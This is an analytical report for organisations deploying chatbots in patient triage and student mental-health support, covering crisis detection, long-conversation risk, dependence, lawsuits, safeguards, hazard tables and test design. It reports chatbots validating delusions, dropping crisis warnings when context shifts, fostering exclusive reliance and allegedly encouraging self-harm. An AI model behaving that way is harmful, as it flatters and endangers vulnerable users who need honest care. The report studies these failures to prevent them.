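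OpenAI has published an example of the reply it now wants in such conversations. A frightened user writes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. The reply treats his fear as real without accepting his explanation for it, a distinction that a sycophantic model fails to make.

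### Crisis signals that depend on context

People in crisis don't always say so. Suppose a student asks the university's chatbot to help her write a letter to each member of her family and find a new home for her cat. This is an ordinary request if she is moving abroad, but if she wrote an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without her, she may be preparing for suicide. A filter that checks one message at a time would pass the request in both cases.

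Safeguards can also miss direct signals. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared after researchers added normal test results to a message about suicidal thoughts. A safeguard therefore has to use context to recognize the possible danger in a request like the student's, without letting irrelevant details override a clear warning.

The context may also be in another conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a later conversation can look harmless if the system has no information about an earlier one. The university could solve this by keeping notes on students who mention suicide, but those notes would be extremely sensitive, and students who learned of them might stop being candid.

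Clinicians often disagree about what a chatbot should write. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether chatbot replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. A university that asks one counsellor to approve its chatbot's replies is therefore partly testing whether they match that counsellor's opinions.

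### Why long conversations are riskier

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and the errors are independent, a conversation with ten replies has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. With 100 replies, the chance is about 63%.

The risk per reply can also rise as the conversation continues. A deployer usually places its instructions at the start, and the model predicts each reply from those instructions and everything written since. After 200 friendly exchanges, the conversation may contain 300 words of safety instructions and 30,000 words in which the chatbot has acted as a loyal confidant. Refusing or firmly contradicting the user would then break a well-established pattern, which can make these replies less likely, though the instructions' influence doesn't shrink in strict proportion to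 their share of the text.

OpenAI tested models on long conversations in which a user asked for instructions for self-harm. It reported that its October 2025 model was safer than the earlier one and that its safety declined less as the conversation went on. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the post what the 95% figure measures. If it is the share of whole conversations without a failure, then one difficult conversation in 20 contains a failure. If it is the share of individual replies, and errors are independent, a conversation with 50 difficult replies has about a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. A university should ask its provider which of these a reliability figure measures.

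### Dependence

OpenAI describes unhealthy reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The student who gradually stopped attending seminars and discussed this only with the chatbot would fit that description. The chatbot was always available and required nothing in return, so each conversation with it was easier than the one she was avoiding. She could come to rely on it without believing that it was human or in love with her.

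It is hard to establish how often chatbots cause this. Heavy users may be lonely because the chatbot has replaced their friends, or they may use it heavily because they were already lonely. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, but we can't tell from that figure which came first. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot more or less and following their social lives for long enough.

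OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people, and its published example shows how hard this is to do well. A user writes that she prefers talking to AI over real people. The model sensibly replies that it is there to add to the good things people give her, not to replace them. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier than conversations with people. The question might help her understand her difficulty, but it also invites her to keep talking to the chatbot about itself. Asking whom she last enjoyed spending time with would have turned the conversation toward other people.

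Deployers can encourage dependence through the way they measure success. If the university counts return visits, a student who logs on every night will look like a greater success than one who used the chatbot twice and then joined a climbing club.

### What the lawsuits allege

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. According to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), Garcia alleged that her son pulled away from his family because of an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which the company should have prevented. She also alleged that the platform's response was inadequate once he started to mention harming himself. She testified to Congress that the platform had no way to notify an adult when a teenager was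 spending too much time with chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. The court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement left her allegations untested at trial. Nine months later, Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt.

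The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son harmful information and encouragement after he began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

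OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blames the harm at least partly on his misuse of the product, because its terms prohibited users from seeking advice about suicide. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI also argues that the family quoted his chat logs selectively. It says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help ignored him. The logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account.

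This argument matters to any deployer whose users may be in distress, because it shows that a provider may rely on such a rule in court. Whether or not the court accepts that defence, a prohibition in the terms does not protect a student who hasn't read them or is too desperate to care.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raine case is now part of that proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families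 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), published the same day, reports that the litigation was still under way, so the families' claims remain allegations.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue strict liability, which requires them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. They say the defects are design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to rely on claims such as negligence.

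Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger.

These cases can't show how often chatbots cause harm, because people rarely sue over conversations that helped them. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and some would die even if ChatGPT never gave a bad reply, so a death after a conversation doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. A history of suicidal thoughts doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause either, since the chatbot could have made an existing danger worse. The complaints are still useful to deployers because they describe in detail how conversations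 can develop over months, which short test prompts would miss.

### The case for offering support anyway

Mental health care is scarce in many places, and a university counselling service may have a waiting list and close at five. If a student would otherwise lie awake alone at three in the morning, a chatbot should be compared with that, not with a good counsellor. It might help her put the problem into words and decide to speak to someone the next day. OpenAI similarly describes ChatGPT as a possible space for people to process their feelings before they turn to friends, family or a professional.

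Some people also find it easier to tell a machine about something they are ashamed of. This is an advantage, but it increases the university's responsibility. If a student tells only the chatbot that she is thinking about suicide, her disclosure helps only if the chatbot can persuade her to talk to a person or bring one in.

The strongest evidence for such a service would come from a randomised trial, which the university should read closely. Suppose a supplier shows that students who used its purpose-built chatbot for a month improved by six points on a depression scale, while those on a waiting list improved by two. The four-point difference is encouraging, but part of it may come from expecting to get better or simply having something to talk to. If a third group had chatted with a model about films and improved by five points, the therapeutic content would account for only one of those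 four points.

The UK government's experiment on personal advice used that more demanding comparison, and the advice did no more good than casual conversation. This doesn't mean that neither conversation helped, because the experiment compared them with each other. But the result is a reason for the university to ask what the control group did in a supplier's study.

Staff supervision can also account for much of a trial's safety record. Suppose the supplier's staff read every conversation and caught nine out of ten dangerous replies before anyone acted on them, leaving two students exposed to danger. Without the staff, 20 would have been exposed. The trial would be good evidence that the software is safe under this supervision, but very weak evidence that it is safe on its own.

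Researchers may also have excluded people at immediate risk of suicide, but the university can't stop such people from using its chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot differs even more from the system in the trial, because its developer built it for many uses, from recipes to computer code, and may replace the underlying model at any time. A favourable result for a specialised, supervised system therefore doesn't show that a general-purpose one would work as well, which would need a new trial.

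### What companies have changed

In autumn 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. If the age checks work, the ban will remove both the risk to those teenagers and any benefit they got from the conversations.

OpenAI has mostly tried to change how ChatGPT responds. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It also introduced parental controls that month. In October it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians and published three sets of results.

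| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Score on automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

All the results point to an improvement, but its size varies. On emotional reliance, the automated tests imply that failures fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians saw a drop of 42%. The comparisons used different older models as baselines, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the automated score partly measures how well the model learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply. The clinicians' smaller figure is therefore probably safer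 to plan around.

OpenAI didn't publish how often undesired replies occurred in live use before the update, which makes the first column hard to interpret. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning got one relevant reply a week, there would still be either 42,000 or 4,200 undesired replies a week. The failure rates in the automated tests can't be used to estimate the rate in live use, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for those tests.

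In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize warning signs that build up over time. A separate model writes these short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In its tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

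These percentages also come without a baseline. If they are relative changes, a 50% improvement could take the model from 40% safe responses to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and a university would judge those two results very differently. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because a false note about a past crisis could affect later conversations with someone who was never in danger. OpenAI reports no meaningful change in the quality of everyday chats.

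The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others but not delusions or dependence, even though both can develop over weeks. OpenAI has compared its new models mainly with its own older ones. Those comparisons show progress, but not whether a student would be better off with ChatGPT than with a counsellor, a friend or no chatbot.

OpenAI also lets adult users nominate a friend or relative whom it may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). But students have to set this up in advance, and the most isolated students may have nobody to nominate.

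OpenAI describes Trusted Contact, the safety summaries and the parental controls as features of ChatGPT, so a university that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model may not get any of them. Its chatbot may use a better-trained model but still have no record of what a student wrote last week and no way to contact someone who could help her.

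## Defining the model's role and the errors that can be accepted

A deployer can put some of the easiest safeguards in place before testing anything. For example, the clinic can decide that its assistant will never write to a patient, and the university can decide that its chatbot won't discuss medication. These limits remove some ways of causing harm, but they usually make the model less useful too.

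### Whether a language model is needed

The clinic wants a nurse to read urgent messages sooner, which it could arrange without a language model. A form could ask every patient about chest pain, breathing and bleeding before they type, and alert a nurse if anyone ticks a box. This would collect facts that patients often leave out, but it wouldn't help someone whose emergency isn't on the form. The clinic could also have a nurse start an hour earlier, which would be enough time to read the 40 messages that arrived overnight if each takes a minute.

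Another candidate is a conventional statistical model such as logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word from past messages and combines the weights into a probability that a new message is urgent. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic regression with keyword rules and three language models on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians had judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard, such as a metabolic emergency or escalating drug use.

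| Method | Hazards caught (of 165) | Harmless messages flagged (of 1,835) | Cost if one miss equals 25 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 10 | 32 | 3,907 |
| Logistic regression | 160 | 1,665 | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 | 3,137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 | 3,052 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 4,060 |
| A clinician reads everything and misses nothing | 165 | 1,835 | 1,835 |

The last row and the last column were calculated for this report. The penalty of 25 comes from Basu and colleagues, who used it to train another of their systems.

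The regression caught so many hazards mainly because it flagged 91% of all messages. When the researchers set it to flag no more than a fifth of the harmless messages, it caught only 30% of the hazards. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 caught about as many with fewer false alarms, so they were probably a little better at telling hazardous messages from harmless ones. But they returned only a yes or no, so the researchers couldn't lower a threshold to catch more hazards.

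On these figures, only the regression does better than having a clinician read everything, and the difference is slight. If the clinic counts a miss as 50 false alarms, as it did when setting its referral threshold, the regression's weighted error total rises to 1,915 and having a clinician read everything does better. A clinic with results like these should spend its money on reading messages faster.

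Other clinics may get different results. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, report that GPT-4o judged urgency correctly 97.5% of the time after they trained it on messages from one health system in Illinois. They had only 280 labelled messages for training and testing combined, so the result is much less certain than it looks. They also ran a logistic regression to test whether a language model was worth the added complexity, and the clinic should do the same with its own messages.

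### Writing down the intended use

If a language model still seems worthwhile, the deployer should write down who will use it, on whom, for what and with which inputs, and what it must never do. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, considers a poorly defined purpose a potentially serious failure in medical software because it undermines the evidence and later monitoring (*Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software*, 2023). The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* suggests that a purpose is probably unsuitable if the developer couldn't produce clinical evidence for it. A purpose such as "improves patient safety" would fail this check.

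The clinic's statement might read:

> The assistant proposes a label (emergency, same-day or routine) for messages that registered adult patients type in English into the clinic's website form. It receives the message, the patient's age and a list of current medicines. A triage nurse reads every message and confirms or changes its label before she works through the list. The assistant never writes to patients and never hides or closes a message. Messages about children or in other languages go to the top of the nurse's list without a label.

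Each restriction on the model's role creates work. For example, 8% of the patients in Basu and colleagues' sample were under 18, and a parent or guardian wrote for them. A clinic that excludes children therefore needs a way to recognise messages about them, especially those sent from a parent's own account.

### What a wellbeing tool promises

"Supporting student wellbeing" is also too vague to test. In *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, a study led from Cornell University, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) ask designers to state which benefit a tool guarantees, for whom, and through which "active ingredient", meaning a mechanism that research has shown to work. They interviewed 24 experts in technology, policy and clinical care and analysed more than 100 US policy documents.

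They explain the options with four analogies. An over-the-counter drug guarantees relief from a particular condition. A primary care provider does too, but must also refer the patient elsewhere if the treatment doesn't work. A nutritional supplement promises healthy people only a general improvement. A yoga instructor promises the same, but how well the instructor teaches also affects how much the exercise helps.

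The deployer's main concern should depend on which analogy fits the tool. The experts put safety and effectiveness first for a tool that resembles a drug, but for one that resembles a supplement, they worried more that people would use it in place of treatment or friends.

The university might promise to teach students with everyday stress an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which they identify a negative thought and look for a more balanced one. There is some evidence for this exercise. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, a 2017 trial with college students, found a significant reduction in depression among those who used a CBT chatbot called Woebot for two weeks, compared with a group that received only information. The researchers also expected less anxiety but didn't confirm it, so the university shouldn't promise that based on this trial. It also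 can't assume that a new chatbot will teach the exercise as well as Woebot did.

"Guarantee" is a strong word for any psychological treatment, so it makes more sense to apply it to what the university will take responsibility for. The university can guarantee that a student who mentions suicide is offered a person to talk to, but not that the student will feel better. The clinicians in the Cornell study considered proper suicide risk assessment and a guaranteed referral "non-negotiable". The university should therefore promise only modest benefits from its chatbot, as it would for a supplement, but hold it to a primary care provider's duty to refer.

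### How much to let the model do

In the narrowest design, the model only sorts messages, and people write every reply in advance. Woebot's managers described this approach in *AI at Woebot Health* (Gallagher and Srinivasan, 2023). A language model could assign a user's message to a category, and the software would choose a reply that staff had written with clinical oversight. A separate program checked each message for signs of danger before any language model received it. A wrong category could still lead to an unsuitable reply, but the model couldn't write one itself. The company used generated replies only in supervised studies.

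One of those studies, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a generative version of Woebot for two weeks. Users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the scripted one, though the two groups were about equally satisfied. The researchers all worked for Woebot's maker, and the trial was too small to establish differences between the groups, but the gap in understanding is large enough to take seriously as a possible drawback of scripting.

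Woebot's maker retired the app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). Aguilar's *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) reports that the company's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products based on language models. Cooper and colleagues add that Woebot faced competition from chatbots whose makers didn't seek approval. Harm from Woebot's scripted replies is not among the reasons given in any of these accounts.

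In a somewhat wider role, the model drafts replies for a professional to edit and send. This keeps the professional's judgement, but it may save little time. In live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and didn't consistently save time. In one live study of GPT-4, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. Newer models may write better drafts, but reading them will still take time.

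The model could instead answer students directly, using only documents that the university has approved. Legal research tools that work this way still produce false statements, so the university might have the software display the approved passage rather than a paraphrase. The model could then pick the wrong passage but couldn't misstate it. This works for questions about exam extensions, but approved documents won't help much when a student has just been through a break-up.

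The widest design lets the model advise freely. It can then respond to problems nobody anticipated, but that also makes this design the hardest to test. Information for Practice's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* reports that people who used Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, had meaningfully lower symptoms after eight weeks than people who didn't. But a human monitored every interaction and intervened if a response was harmful.

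The clinic should choose the narrowest design, since its nurses already write the replies. The university could mix designs. The model could write the sentence that reflects a student's problem back to her, which is where scripted Woebot was weakest, and staff could write the exercises and everything about danger.

### Listing the hazards

Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies that the generative version of Woebot produced and found no breach of their rules, which banned medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and off-topic answers. One reply told a user who felt hungover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". It passed because no rule covered encouraging people to drink. A deployer can only test for hazards it has thought of, so it should ask nurses, counsellors, patients and students to suggest others.

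For each hazard, the deployer should estimate how bad the harm would be and how often it might happen. Some organisations score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, which gives a rare death (5 × 1) the same score as a daily nuisance (1 × 5). It is safer to keep the two estimates separate and require a safeguard for every hazard that could kill someone.

The figures in the next two tables are illustrative. The first table assumes that the clinic receives 10,000 messages a year, including 100 emergencies and 1,000 same-day cases. The pass marks apply to the assistant's labels before the nurse corrects them, because her corrections would hide its mistakes.

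| Hazard at the clinic | Worst likely harm | First guess, cases per year | Pass mark before launch | Stop using the assistant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It labels an emergency "same-day" or "routine" | Death or permanent injury | 5 | At most 2 in 100 emergencies, and no more than nurses miss | A wrong label contributes to one death or serious injury |
| It labels a same-day case "routine" | Illness gets worse but is treatable | 60 | At most 5 in 100 same-day cases | Spot checks find more than 8 in 100 for two weeks running |
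| It labels a routine message "emergency" | Real emergencies wait longer | 500 | At most 6 in 100 routine messages | Nurses can't clear the emergency list within 15 minutes on three days in a week |
| It misses more urgent cases among patients with limited English | Any of the above, concentrated in one group | Unknown | Miss rate at most 2 percentage points higher than for other patients | A monthly check finds a gap above 4 points |
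| It fails and returns no label | Depends on the message | 10 | Every unlabelled message in the test reaches a nurse | One message goes missing |

| Hazard at the university | Worst likely harm | Pass mark before launch | Stop using the chatbot if |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't offer a person to a student at risk of suicide | Death | Offers one in at least 98 of 100 test conversations where clinicians think it should | It misses one student who then comes to serious harm |
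| It endorses a delusion or a plan to self-harm | Death or psychosis | No such reply in 500 difficult test conversations | Staff confirm one such reply |
| Students use it in place of friends, seminars or counselling | Isolation and delayed treatment | In a trial, students who have it attend and socialise no less than those who don't | Counsellors link three cases to it in a term |

The guesses are only there to help the deployer decide what to test first, and it should replace them with measurements.

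### Comparing with present practice

A clinic can't judge whether a 98% pass mark is good enough until it knows how it performs now. Suppose nurses read messages in order of arrival, so an emergency waits 90 minutes on average and never more than two hours. With the assistant, 98 of the year's 100 emergencies wait ten minutes, but the assistant and the nurse both miss the other two, which wait four hours. The average wait falls to about 15 minutes, but two patients wait at least two hours longer than they would have before, which could be fatal.

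The clinic should compare the assistant with present practice plus any cheap improvements it could make anyway, rather than with perfection. If having a nurse start earlier cut the average wait to 30 minutes and the longest to an hour, the assistant would still have the better average, but the clinic would have a harder choice.

Basu and colleagues required software that triages messages without a clinician to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless messages. They based this standard on the trial of an approved device that detects diabetic eye disease. None of the systems they tested met it. This is good evidence against letting those systems work alone, but the researchers didn't measure how well the staff who normally sort such messages would have done.

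For the university, present practice includes the counselling service's waiting list and the general-purpose chatbots that students already use at home. Almost any chatbot would look helpful if the university compared it only with no support at all.

### Setting the marks before seeing results

If the clinic hopes for 98% and gets 95%, someone will point out that 95% is impressive. The clinic can resist that argument much more easily if it has already written down why it needs 98%. It can still change the threshold, but it will have to say openly what was wrong with its original reason.

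Basu and colleagues did set their targets in advance. Besides the standard for software working alone, they set a lower one for software that flags messages for a clinician to review, which had to catch at least 80% of hazards. One of the two approaches they recommend caught 85.5% and sent 73% of messages for review. However, they chose its settings by searching thousands of combinations on the same 2,000 messages, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on new ones. The clinic should choose both the settings and the targets before the final test, and run that test on new messages.

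Stopping conditions shouldn't require proof of harm, because pausing the assistant disrupts the clinic little if its nurses can still sort messages by hand, while continuing could lead to a patient's death. The clinic should name one person who can switch the assistant off without asking the manager who bought it.

### Who should decide, and how strictly

The clinic's managers gain if the assistant saves money, but the patients bear the risk of its mistakes, so managers shouldn't decide alone which errors are acceptable. They could ask a group of patients whether they'd accept two four-hour waits a year in return for 98 much shorter ones. The nurses should have a say too, because they will deal with the false alarms. A majority might still accept errors that fall mostly on other people, so the clinic's table has a separate limit for patients with limited English.

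Cooper and colleagues deliberately left patients and users out of their interviews because they were studying risks that aren't yet fully observable. That is a fair reason to ask experts which risks exist, but it doesn't help settle which risks are acceptable.

Their experts disagreed about whether a benefit to many people can justify severe harm to a few. Most from medicine, health policy and health technology thought it could. One, a psychiatric nurse practitioner, compared chatbots to lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Others, mainly from ethics and design, objected to judging a chatbot only by its effect on the whole population when those harmed might include a teenager who kills himself.

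The comparison with lamotrigine supports a stricter standard than the people who make it may intend. The nurse practitioner discusses the risk with each patient, who can refuse the drug. But a patient at the clinic may not know that a label could delay her care, and a student in crisis is badly placed to weigh a one-in-1,000 risk. Accepting rare harm is easier to justify if people know about the risk and have a real alternative, such as ringing the clinic.

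A strict standard can also leave people without help. Woebot's maker wrote its replies by hand, ran trials and sought approval, but its app has shut down, while chatbots that met no such standard are still available. Woebot's users may have moved to something riskier. Some founders still favour a strict standard. Joe Braidwood closed his own therapy chatbot, Yara AI (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*). He wrote that for someone in crisis AI is "Not just inadequate. Dangerous" (Behavioral Health Business, 2025, *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns and Blurred Line*). This is one founder's judgement rather than a measurement, but he had a financial reason to conclude the opposite.

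The objection is strongest against demanding proof of large benefits from a tool that can do little harm. A scripted breathing exercise, for example, is worth offering even if it helps only a few students. The objection is much weaker against the marks for suicide risk and delusions, because a chatbot that fails those could leave a student worse off than having no chatbot. If the university's chatbot fails them, the university can remove the open-ended conversation, keep the exercises and the link to a counsellor, and spend what it saves on longer counselling hours.

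## Testing the model before anyone relies on it

The clinic now has its pass marks, but its clinicians don't have time to test the dozens of available models on real messages. Public benchmarks can shorten the list. A benchmark is a shared set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so the clinic can compare models before collecting its own data.

### Using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist

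OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark for medical conversations, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model being tested replies to the user's last message. A second model then checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

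A dangerous reply can still earn a fair score under this system. For example, a conversation might offer ten points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, six for asking when the pain began and four for plain language. A reply that omits only the ambulance would get 50%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 overall, xAI's Grok 3 0.54 and Google's Gemini 2.5 0.52, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. These are averages of partial credit, so 0.60 doesn't mean 60% of o3's replies were safe. TechRound reports that when a model answered the same question 16 times, its worst score could be a third below its average.

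Those models and the benchmark now have successors. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's). Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built it, had physicians deliberately try to make models fail in about a third of the examples. GPT-5.4 scored highest when used inside a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, beating GPT-5.4 on its own, every other model tested, and physicians with unlimited time and web access.

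OpenAI launched that product together with the benchmark on which it ranked first. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, warn that a company can use such a joint release to suggest it is ahead of its competitors. The ranking may well be right, but the clinic should look for a comparison by someone else before relying on it.

The clinic can't judge from either benchmark whether its assistant is safe. HealthBench scores written replies, but the assistant has to assign one label to a message that may leave out many of the facts. OpenAI also published the HealthBench test data, so later models may have trained on it. The clinic can reasonably use the scores to drop the clearly weaker models and choose two or three others to test further.

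### Building a test set from local cases

A system can perform almost perfectly on its developer's data and do worse elsewhere. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that includes health systems, developers and patient advocates, gives an example in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*. Verily, a health technology company, built a filter to detect messages from people in a mental health crisis. In the internal evaluation, the filter caught 99.0% of crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of other messages. In an external evaluation, it still caught 98.2% of crisis messages but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the others.

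The clinic should therefore test on messages its own patients sent, spelling mistakes included. The assistant should get only the inputs named in its intended use. If someone leaves in a doctor's later note, the test will be much too easy. The clinic also needs to remove names and check that privacy law and its contract with the provider allow this use of the messages.

It should then split the messages by patient into a development set and a final set. Staff can use the development set as often as they like to improve the instructions, but nobody should run the model on the final set until they have settled everything. Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions on 300 emergencies, and every version would catch 95% in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 97% by luck. Staff would pick that version, and it would fall back to 95% in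 use.

At least two clinicians, and preferably three, should label each message without seeing the assistant's label or one another's. The clinic should also measure how far they agree, and the simple percentage is misleading here. Suppose two nurses read 1,000 messages and each marks 20 as emergencies, but only five are the same messages. They agree on 97% of the messages, because nearly all of them are plainly not emergencies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

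κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two nurses who each marked 2% of messages at random would agree 96.1% of the time, so κ is (0.970 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.23. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because 0.23 is low, the clinic should rewrite its definition of an emergency before it tests any model.

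Clinicians will still disagree about some messages after discussion. The clinic should keep these messages in the test, because dropping them would make it easier than the work the assistant will face in practice. It should decide before the test which labels it will accept for each one, and report the results separately. Where possible, it should also find out what happened to the patient, since three clinicians can agree and still be wrong.

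The last job is to keep test messages out of the model's training data, because a model may reproduce the answer to a case it was trained on. Published case reports and exam questions carry the most risk. Private messages are safer, but staff may have pasted some into a chatbot, or the contract may let the provider train on what the clinic sends. Messages written after the model's training data ends avoid most of the problem. If the model does noticeably better on older messages of similar difficulty, it may have been trained on them. The clinic should also remove any test message that resembles an example in the instructions it gives the model.

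### How many emergencies the test needs

Suppose the assistant catches all 300 emergencies in the final set. This doesn't show that it never misses one. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1% and 300 emergencies, that chance is about 5%, so a clean result could still come from an assistant that misses one emergency in 100. The general version is the rule of three:

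highest plausible miss rate after no misses ≈ 3 / n

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 emergencies without a miss.

If the assistant catches 285 of the 300 emergencies, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The clinic had decided to allow at most two missed emergencies in 100. Six misses in 300 would meet that limit exactly, but the true miss rate could then be as high as 4.3%. If the clinic wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 2%, it can accept only one miss.

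Even a good assistant, one that truly missed 1% of emergencies, would fail that test about four times in five. With 1,000 emergencies, the clinic could accept up to 12 misses, and the same assistant would pass about four times in five. The clinic has to decide in advance whether its pass mark applies to the measured miss rate or to the highest plausible one, because the choice affects how many cases it needs.

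These figures assume that the emergencies differ from one another more than the variants in the ChatGPT Health test did.

Finding enough emergencies is the hard part. If 2% of messages are emergencies, a random sample needs 15,000 messages to contain 300 of them. The clinic plans for a rate of only 1%, so it would need 30,000 messages, or three years' worth. Staff could instead enrich the sample by searching old messages for words such as "chest" and "breathe", and by tracing patients who went to hospital soon after writing.

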